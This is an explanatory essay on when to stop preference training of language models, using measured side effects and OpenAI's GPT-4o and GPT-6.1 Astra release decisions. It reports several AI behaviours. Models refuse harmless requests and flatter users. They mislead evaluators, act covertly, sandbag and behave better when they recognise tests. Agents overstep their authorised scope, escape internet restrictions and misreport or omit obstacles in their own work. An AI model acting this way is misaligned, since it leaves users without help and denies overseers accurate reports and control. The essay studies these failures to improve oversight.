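A checkpoint with a high target score may have become worse at things the score doesn't measure. It may give in to users who are wrong, write at needless length, or fail at tasks the judges never saw. Testing checkpoints saved during training can reveal these side effects and show whether stopping earlier would have avoided them. Comparing the model only before and after training can show that something got worse, but not when.

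### Lost capability

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a general test before alignment minus its score afterwards. A single average may not show which tasks got worse. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO on questions about company filings, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. The preference pairs rewarded long analytical answers and choosing the right software tool. Yuan tested the model on three tasks, with 160 items for each. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from a passage (97.5 per cent before, 97.0 after) and fell from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent at writing tool calls. It fell from 93.8 to 63.6 per cent at sorting questions into five categories, where the model had to reply with just a label.

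The sorting task got worse from the start. The preference margin in the table measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answers over the rejected ones, relative to the starting model.

| Training step | Preference margin | Sorted correctly | Invented label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.8% | – | – |
| 20 | 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 24–30 | 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
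| 84–98 | 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 180 | 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The margin grew throughout, and at the end it was almost as large on held-out pairs, so the run looked fine by this measure. A developer willing to lose at most five points on sorting would have had to reject every checkpoint after the start, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The developer would have had to change the data or the method. The loss may have occurred because the preference data contained no short labels, but Yuan points out that three tasks are too few to establish this. Some of the early loss may also have come from starting at the full learning rate. This is a single-author preprint about one small model and synthetic data, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

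The scoring method also matters. Around the middle of the run, extraction accuracy was 61.6 per cent under exact matching. Most of the apparent errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8 per cent when Yuan accepted both forms. A developer using exact matching might have stopped the run over a change of format, which matters only if the software that reads the output needs the exact form.

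*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, stopping when the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, has fallen by 2 to 5 per cent. Such a limit could easily miss a narrow failure. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 30-point drop in accuracy in one subject alone would lower an equally weighted average by about half a point. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained at different DPO penalty weights. In one model, accuracy on school maths problems peaked at a setting where scores on separate logic tests were strongly negative. In another, settings with larger preference margins tended to have lower logic scores (correlation −0.91 over 13 settings).

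When a limit measure falls, the developer can check whether the ability is gone or only suppressed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests testing this with careful prompting or a few worked examples. If these restore the ability, a better prompt may fix the problem without changing the stopping point.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it in 2025. Preference optimisation is usually suspected of causing it, since people often like to be agreed with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that, in one well-known set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

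Two papers tested this on OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with a published checkpoint for each training stage, and reached different conclusions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when challenged with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it acknowledge its mistake. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three other tests.

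| Test of OLMo 3 | Before DPO | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after one objection (Blank) | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Gives up a correct answer over four stronger rebuttals (Yang) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Takes the user's side on matters of opinion (Yang) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image in personal advice (Yang) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

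Yang and colleagues tested three models. Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. They conclude that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The results are compatible. Yang and colleagues used tests that put more pressure on the model or asked for opinions, and OLMo 3 already gave way in most cases before DPO, which left less room for an increase. A test with a low starting rate is more useful as a limit measure because it can show deterioration. Agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final stage of reinforcement learning, after DPO, so a developer who checked it only at the end of preference optimisation would have missed that increase.

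Stopping earlier would not have done much to limit the increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found. They trained the model on random subsets of the data, and sycophancy grew along much the same curve as success at learning the preferences. About 75,000 pairs, less than a third of the full dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. A developer who used fewer pairs to limit sycophancy would therefore have lost much of the preference learning too.

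The choice of models to write the answers mattered more. For nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. The larger model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6 per cent. Reversing the labels is not a practical fix, because it teaches the model to prefer weak answers, but the experiment identifies the cause. A practical alternative is to let a judge choose from answers by many models. Tülu 3, which was trained on data of that kind, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

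The developer has to test the trained model, because reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9 per cent of the preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones, and filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports very little sign of sycophancy in these data, even with refined detectors.

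### Longer answers and needless refusals

Training on preferences often makes answers longer, which costs users time and developers computing power. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a reward model with GRPO, and its average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). They then multiplied each answer's reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

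$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for that prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an answer of average length keeps 67 per cent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 50 per cent. The longer answer therefore has to earn a third more to come out equal. Subtracting a length penalty works less well because a worthless answer can then gain simply by being short. With multiplication, an answer with a reward of zero stays at zero whatever its length.

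The corrected reward brought a similar improvement with almost no increase in length. In a separate maths experiment, it cut the average answer on hard competition problems from 12,885 to 8,760 tokens while the score rose from 41 to 44 per cent. A cap of about 4,000 tokens lowered the score to 32.5 per cent. A developer who treats length as a limit measure should therefore try correcting the reward before stopping the run or cutting answers short.

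The source of the preference labels and the number of training rounds also affect answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained to prefer the answers of the larger of two models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes repeated rounds of DPO that improved quality but made answers wordier until researchers added a length penalty.

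Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but they also came to refuse more than 20 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. Both refusal rates rose as training went on, so stopping earlier would have reduced needless refusals but left the models refusing fewer harmful requests.

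Lu and colleagues reduced needless refusals without losing the safety gains by first training the model to represent harmful and harmless-looking requests differently. The content of the safety examples also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request was unsafe refused fewer harmless requests than models whose examples included a refusal sentence. This held at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. Lu and colleagues used supervised examples, not preference pairs, so their figures don't carry over directly to preference optimisation, but the same limit measure applies.

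### Less varied and less calibrated answers

A model can become more predictable while its individual answers improve. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from OLMo 3 checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The general assistant lost 38 per cent of the pretrained model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, another 23 per cent during DPO and 5 per cent during reinforcement learning. The reasoning version lost 62 per cent during supervised fine-tuning and 4 per cent during DPO. DPO seems to have reduced variety less in the reasoning version because little was left.

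The target score may not reflect this loss of variety. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 per cent of the time, although variety had fallen by 63 per cent. The judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not detect that a model kept writing much the same story.

Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from the model no longer giving wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, and 83 per cent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 38 per cent on a programming test. A developer who uses variety as a limit measure should measure it only among acceptable answers, or the limit will penalise improvement. Long training can also make a model unable to solve some problems it could once solve, as in the maths experiments of Qi and colleagues. *Outcome-based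 Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models under reinforcement learning at first solved training questions faster than the starting model, but eventually solved fewer with the same number of attempts.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the penalised objective itself favours uniform answers. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each half the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the model that maximises the objective gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the judges. With a weight of 0.1, the top of the usual range, it gives A 98 per cent of the time. Besides stopping early, another remedy is to change the objective. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that rewarding variety as well as quality made answers more varied while keeping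 their quality.

The same sharpening can harm calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on identical data and found that supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), by contrast, the average calibration error was 0.112 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.101 after DPO, and 0.087 after a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain pairs. The confidence figures in *TUR-DPO* came from verifiers and judges, so they are weak evidence of the model's own confidence.

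Neither comparison tracked calibration during a training run, so the evidence doesn't show when to stop. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training damages calibration largely because developers don't measure it. Adding calibration as a limit measure takes little extra work if the developer already has questions with known answers.

### Judges who approve more wrong answers

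Developers can detect all these side effects by testing for them, but they have more trouble noticing when the judges become less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this problem with human evaluators. In one task, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

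Correctness hardly improved after training, but approval rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
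| Programming, two simple tests as reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

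The main criticism is that major bugs in training caused much of the result, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In their longer account, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, they explain that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually could not find the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they trained a newer model with the full story and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

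The replication covered only the reading task with the general reward model, not the human study. When the replicators put the truncation back into their new set-up, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training as it had in the original code, so the truncation does not explain the whole difference. The original authors replied that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates judges who lack time to check it.

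The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a well-built pipeline. But the study does show that approval can rise in a run that teaches the model almost nothing useful. If $c$ is the share of correct answers, and judges approve a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{approval} = ct+(1-c)f.$$

Suppose half the answers are correct and judges approve 70 per cent of the correct ones. If $f$, the share of wrong answers they approve, rises from 45 to 70 per cent, overall approval rises from 57.5 to 70 per cent with no gain in correctness. A developer whose target was 65 per cent approval would stop and record a success, even if a bug caused the rise. To catch this, the developer can include questions with known answers at every checkpoint and track $f$. If $f$ rises, the developer has reason to distrust the approval score and repair the judging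 before continuing.

### Models that recognise the test

A test of behaviour can fail in a similar way if the model recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13 per cent of the time before this training and 0.4 per cent afterwards.

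The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The same problem affects any exit condition based on how often a model misbehaves in tests, although the training here was not ordinary preference optimisation.

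Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the scenarios it recognises as tests and 15 per cent of the others. If it recognises 20 per cent of scenarios as tests, the measured failure rate is $0.2\times2+0.8\times15$, or 12.4 per cent. If further training teaches it to recognise 80 per cent, the rate falls to 4.6 per cent. The model then meets an exit condition of "below 5 per cent", although it still misbehaves in 15 per cent of the scenarios it does not recognise as tests.

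Reporting the failure rate separately for recognised and unrecognised scenarios would reveal the problem in this example. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios it fails to recognise may be easier or harder than the others. More realistic tests help, as do experiments that keep the task the same but change whether the model believes it is being tested. If the failure rate falls only when the model believes it is being tested, the developer has no good reason to count the fall as progress.

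### Fixing side effects without stopping

Several methods are meant to prevent side effects of any kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of a model before and after RLHF. This simple method gave a better trade-off between alignment and retained ability than the alternatives they compared, and it also gives the developer a range of models to test without further training.

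Other methods constrain the training itself. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* adjusts each safety update so that, to a first approximation, it does not increase the loss on a set of general examples. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result without agreeing with users more than the starting model did. These methods, too, protect only what the developer has chosen to measure.

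When a checkpoint breaks a limit, which remedy to try depends on when the limit measure began to worsen. If it was steady and then worsened late in the run, keeping an earlier checkpoint is easy and loses little of the target gain. If it worsened in step with the target's improvement, as sycophancy did in OLMo 3, an earlier checkpoint gives up much of the gain, and better data or a constraint is more promising. If it worsened almost at once, as the sorting task did, there may be no earlier checkpoint worth keeping.

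### Choosing limit measures

Limit measures should cover what the judges cannot see or are likely to favour too much. At least one should test a task that customers rely on but that is unlike the preference data. The list should be short, because an undamaged model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent limits passes all five only 59 per cent of the time.

The developer must also decide whether a checkpoint passes when its measured score is within the limit or only when the data rule out a breach. Yuan took the stricter approach and counted a task as preserved only if the confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Tool calling failed this test even though its average loss was 3.5 points, because one of the intervals extended to a loss of 5.3 points. Yuan set the 5-point margin by judgement before the main runs.

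Suppose the retailer from the earlier example starts a new run, saves four checkpoints and sets three limits. The assistant must answer at least 94 per cent of refund questions correctly, refuse at most 6 per cent of harmless requests, and withdraw at most 15 per cent of its correct answers when a customer objects. The retailer tests each limit with 500 questions.

| Step | Conversations settled (target) | Refund questions correct | Harmless requests refused | Correct answers withdrawn |
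|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 96% | 3% | 10% |
| 200 | 70% | 96% | 3% | 12% |
| 400 | 75% | 95% | 4% | 14% |
| 600 | 78% | 95% | 5% | 19% |
| 800 | 80% | 93% | 5% | 26% |

Using the target score alone, the retailer would keep step 800. Adding the refund limit would change the choice to step 600, and applying all three limits would change it to step 400. If the data must rule out a breach with 95 per cent confidence, step 200 is the only trained checkpoint that qualifies. At step 400, the true refund accuracy could be as low as 93.4 per cent, and the true share of withdrawn answers could be as high as 16.6 per cent.

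*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) instead compares six checkpoints per training method by target gain and side effects, and identifies those that no other checkpoint beats on both. This would not single out a checkpoint for the retailer, because every checkpoint here with a higher target score is worse on at least one limit. The retailer still has to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

The retailer could demand proof only for the refund limit, where a mistake means a false promise to a customer, and accept the measured values for the other two. Step 400 would still fail because the test has too few refund questions. If its true refund accuracy is 95 per cent, the retailer would need about 3,300 refund questions instead of 500 to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that accuracy is above 94 per cent. At $20,000 for each extra percentage point of conversations settled, the five points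 gained between steps 200 and 400 are worth $100,000, so the larger test is probably a better investment than using the earlier checkpoint.

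## What developers did: rounds of training and two release decisions

The retailer could choose between its checkpoints because it had written down its limits and knew what a percentage point was worth. Developers of large language models face the same choice, but their technical reports seldom explain how they made it. Most state how many rounds of training a model went through, but very few give a reason for stopping there.

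### Published numbers of rounds

Four papers show how practice developed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta wrote *Llama 2* (2023), and a larger Meta team wrote *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published *Tülu 3* (2024) along with its data and code.

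| Model | Rounds | Preferences collected | How the developers compared versions | Reason for not running another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About one | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | Reward model scores and human ratings | None given |
| Llama 2-Chat | Five | More than a million comparisons, in weekly batches | Latest reward model first, then human ratings of major versions | None given |
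| Llama 3 | Six | New comparisons and worked examples in every round | Standard tests and human ratings | None given |
| Tülu 3 | One | About 270,000 pairs for the smallest model, mostly ranked by an AI judge | Development tests, with other tests held back until the end | None given |

InstructGPT counts as "about one" round because its developers described a loop that they barely used. They could keep collecting comparisons on the latest model and retraining on them, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models trained with reinforcement learning.

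The InstructGPT team also had to choose a checkpoint from the supervised stage, where the patience rule would have stopped training too early. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but reward model scores and human ratings kept improving, so the team trained for 16 epochs and chose a checkpoint by its reward model score. They fixed reinforcement learning at 256,000 episodes (an episode is one answer to one prompt). An appendix describes a run twice as long on their smallest model. That model's scores on two reading tests started above those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, and drifted slightly below them. The paper doesn't give this as the reason for stopping at 256,000.

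Meta's Llama 2 team stopped buying handwritten example answers at 27,540 because the model's own answers were by then often as good as the ones people wrote, and the money would do more good spent on comparisons. They gave no such reason for ending with the fifth version. The accuracy of their reward models was still rising with the amount of data, and they took this as a sign that more comparisons would bring further improvement.

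Extra rounds also made the models worse at some tasks. The third version of Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming verse, and the team suspected the cause was training each version only on answers from the one before. They began to include the best answers from all earlier versions, which helped. Llama 3's developers kept part of this practice. They trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, but used mainly the newest for DPO.

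Where the table gives no reason for stopping, the developers may have stopped because of a release date, an exhausted budget or a flat curve. "Six rounds" is therefore not evidence that gains end after six. These reports also can't confirm the simulations in which most of the gain came within three rounds, because each real round also brought new kinds of prompts and new methods.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in the version published in *Nature*, describes a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because they had found that longer training against such a reward could lead the model to exploit it. This is a stopping rule for preference optimisation based on an observed harm, but the 400-step limit was set for one model and one reward.

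The Allen Institute's reports show two reasons for continuing training. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the 13-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did worse at maths than an earlier development version, so the team ran two more rounds on maths problems. Later in 2025, the institute released Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then resumed its reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Olmo 3.1, the resulting model, scored at least 4 points higher on several tests and more than 20 points higher on one instruction-following test, so the first release evidently came before its scores had levelled off. Both extensions relied mainly on rewards that a program can check, not on learned preferences.

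### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company with a live product never really finishes post-training. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year, each with new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The main decision is whether to replace the model in service with the latest candidate. OpenAI got this decision wrong in April 2025 and published an unusually detailed account of how it happened.

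OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added another signal, built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

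An invented example shows how three harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal puts an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. With any single change the honest answer still leads by 0.6. With all three it trails by 0.2. Take a starting model that gives each answer half the time and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1. The ideal model for the penalised objective then gives the honest answer

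$$\sigma(0.6/0.1)=99.8\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma(-0.2/0.1)=12\%$$

of the time. Testing the changes one at a time would reveal almost nothing, because the behaviour flips only when the combined lead changes sign. A developer with ten changes can't test all 1,024 combinations, but can test the full combination and the ten versions that each leave one change out.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Before a launch, the company ran four kinds of check:

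- automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model;
- safety evaluations, aimed mostly at users with harmful intentions;
- an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. No release check measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

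The automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures and the update had just trained the model to earn good ratings. The test therefore shared a weakness with the reward, and running it on more users would only have measured the same misleading quantity more precisely.

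A vague impression from testers can outweigh a successful A/B test. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 10 per cent of sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is $0.06/(0.06+0.09)$, or 40 per cent. If the fault is flattery, users may well prefer faulty updates to sound ones, so suppose 90 per cent of faulty updates pass an A/B test and 70 per cent of sound ones do. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, a pass raises the chance of a fault to 46 per cent. These figures are made up, but passing any test that flattering models pass more easily than honest ones should raise the estimated chance of flattery. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch long enough to write a sycophancy test.

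The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because it still had an older model it was willing to serve.

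OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, block a launch. These problems could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of them was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It didn't say how much flattery or deception would be too much.

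### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had another candidate with a mixed record, and this time it decided not to release it. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October as the successor to the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and could handle longer and more complicated tasks with less human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, The Irish Times reported.

The new version was less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what a user had authorised or on honesty about its own work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the model carrying on without asking permission or using outside tools when this was unsafe. In internal tests, it also misreported what it had done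 more often than its predecessor had.

Jain, quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, described the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI hasn't published how it rewarded the model, but a simple calculation shows why persistence, overreach and concealment might grow together. Suppose a finished task earns one point, and a model that needs permission finishes the task 60 per cent of the time if it asks and 90 per cent of the time if it goes ahead without asking. Going ahead then earns 0.3 points more on average. If the grader notices the unauthorised step in one case out of five, the penalty has to exceed 1.5 points before asking scores higher. If the model also learns to leave the step out of its report, and the grader then notices only one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3 points. Training that rewards completion can therefore reward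 overstepping, which in turn increases the reward for leaving the unauthorised step out of the report.

OpenAI planned to keep the model's underlying base and put it through more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relayed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. It chose this over releasing the model with a warning or abandoning the line. In terms of the three stopping decisions, the company refused the release and chose another round of training.

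There is a good technical argument for such a choice. If overstepping increased with persistence, as sycophancy increased with preference learning in OLMo 3, an earlier checkpoint would have lost much of the gain in persistence. In simulated rounds, models that had overoptimised were also hard to repair with further training, whereas models restarted from the original version did well. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reasoned this way, how far back it went, or whether it tried earlier checkpoints first.

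Discarding a version may also have been a smaller loss than it sounds. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the previous model, claimed that GPT-6.1 already existed at the time and that such a model could be trained largely within a week. OpenAI has not published the cost, so this claim warrants caution.

### The model that OpenAI released instead

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models around this time, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the cancelled release were separate decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had resumed by mid-November with the models' internet access cut off.

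On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with long independent tasks. But in early tests they had become easier to persuade to break their rules, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. They were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI was still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

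Incomplete reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than with the cancelled model, and it hasn't published the level of dishonest reporting that blocks a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was clearly better than GPT-6.1 on this point or whether OpenAI accepted in November roughly what it had rejected in September. Accepting it wouldn't necessarily mean that standards fell, because GPT-6.2 may have improved enough at staying within its authorised scope to make the overall risk acceptable, though outsiders can't check that either.

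Even the unchanged test scores are weak evidence of unchanged behaviour, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests grow more misleading as models improve and the stakes rise. The earlier example supports part of this argument. A model that misbehaves in 2 per cent of the tests it recognises and 15 per cent of other scenarios has a measured rate of 8.5 per cent if it recognises half of the scenarios as tests. If a successor recognises 70 per cent, still misbehaves in 2 per cent of those and also scores 8.5 per cent overall, it must misbehave in nearly 24 per cent of the others. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real numbers, and the successor could equally have become worse in the tests it recognises.

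After this episode, OpenAI may have added a regular test for the fault it had found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report of 7 October on two smaller models, lists a test called "Blocker Deception", as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The alignment chapter of the early September report on GPT-6 Astra has no test of that name. The timing suggests that OpenAI added the test in response to the episode, but the company may already have been developing it.

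### Which evidence prevailed

The two release decisions were opposite, though the evidence was similar. In both cases, the model had an improvement that users would notice and a flaw in its character.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Good automated tests, users liked it | Less lazy on hard tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers felt that something was off | Tests found overreach and misreporting |
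| Release test for this fault | None | Tests for both kinds of fault existed |
| Could the fault block a launch? | Not as a formal rule | Yes, by the promise of May 2025 |
| Published threshold | None | None |
| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

The third row probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, already had chapters on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. When GPT-6.1 did worse, the safety staff could point to a measured decline from a released model, whereas the testers in 2025 had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. A limit measure is useful in a dispute partly because someone chose it beforehand.

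Even a test that exists beforehand is an exit condition only if somebody has also fixed the result that would fail a model. OpenAI has said only that its bar for released models is "extremely high". It may have set exact figures in an internal document, or its staff may have looked at the results and judged them too poor. These procedures differ greatly in how well they would resist pressure from a launch date.

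OpenAI made both release decisions, and nobody outside the company had a formal say in either. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch GPT-4o. In 2026 the head of safety systems explained the later decision to the press, which suggests that safety staff had more influence, but it isn't clear from any account which person or committee made that decision, or whether anyone could have overruled them.

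The promise of 2025 may have led to the cancelled release, but other explanations fit as well. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters. The public also hears about only some of these decisions. A company that launches a model despite a worrying test result need not tell anyone, and one that drops an unannounced model in an ordinary month attracts no attention, so two known cases can't show how often either happens.

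Both cases are also weak evidence about when to stop preference optimisation, because neither shows that a shorter run would have avoided the fault. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the reward signals, the data and the use of memory together, and it published no experiment that separates their effects. GPT-6.1 Astra went through reinforcement learning on long tasks, and learned preferences may have been only a small part of that training. The account of GPT-4o suggests that the mixture of rewards was at fault, and a developer with the wrong mixture would do better to correct it than to train on it for fewer steps.

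Outside assessors may eventually supply some of the missing information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, both of which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo is to have six people inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. One claim it will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Outsiders reading company reports have so far had to take this on trust.

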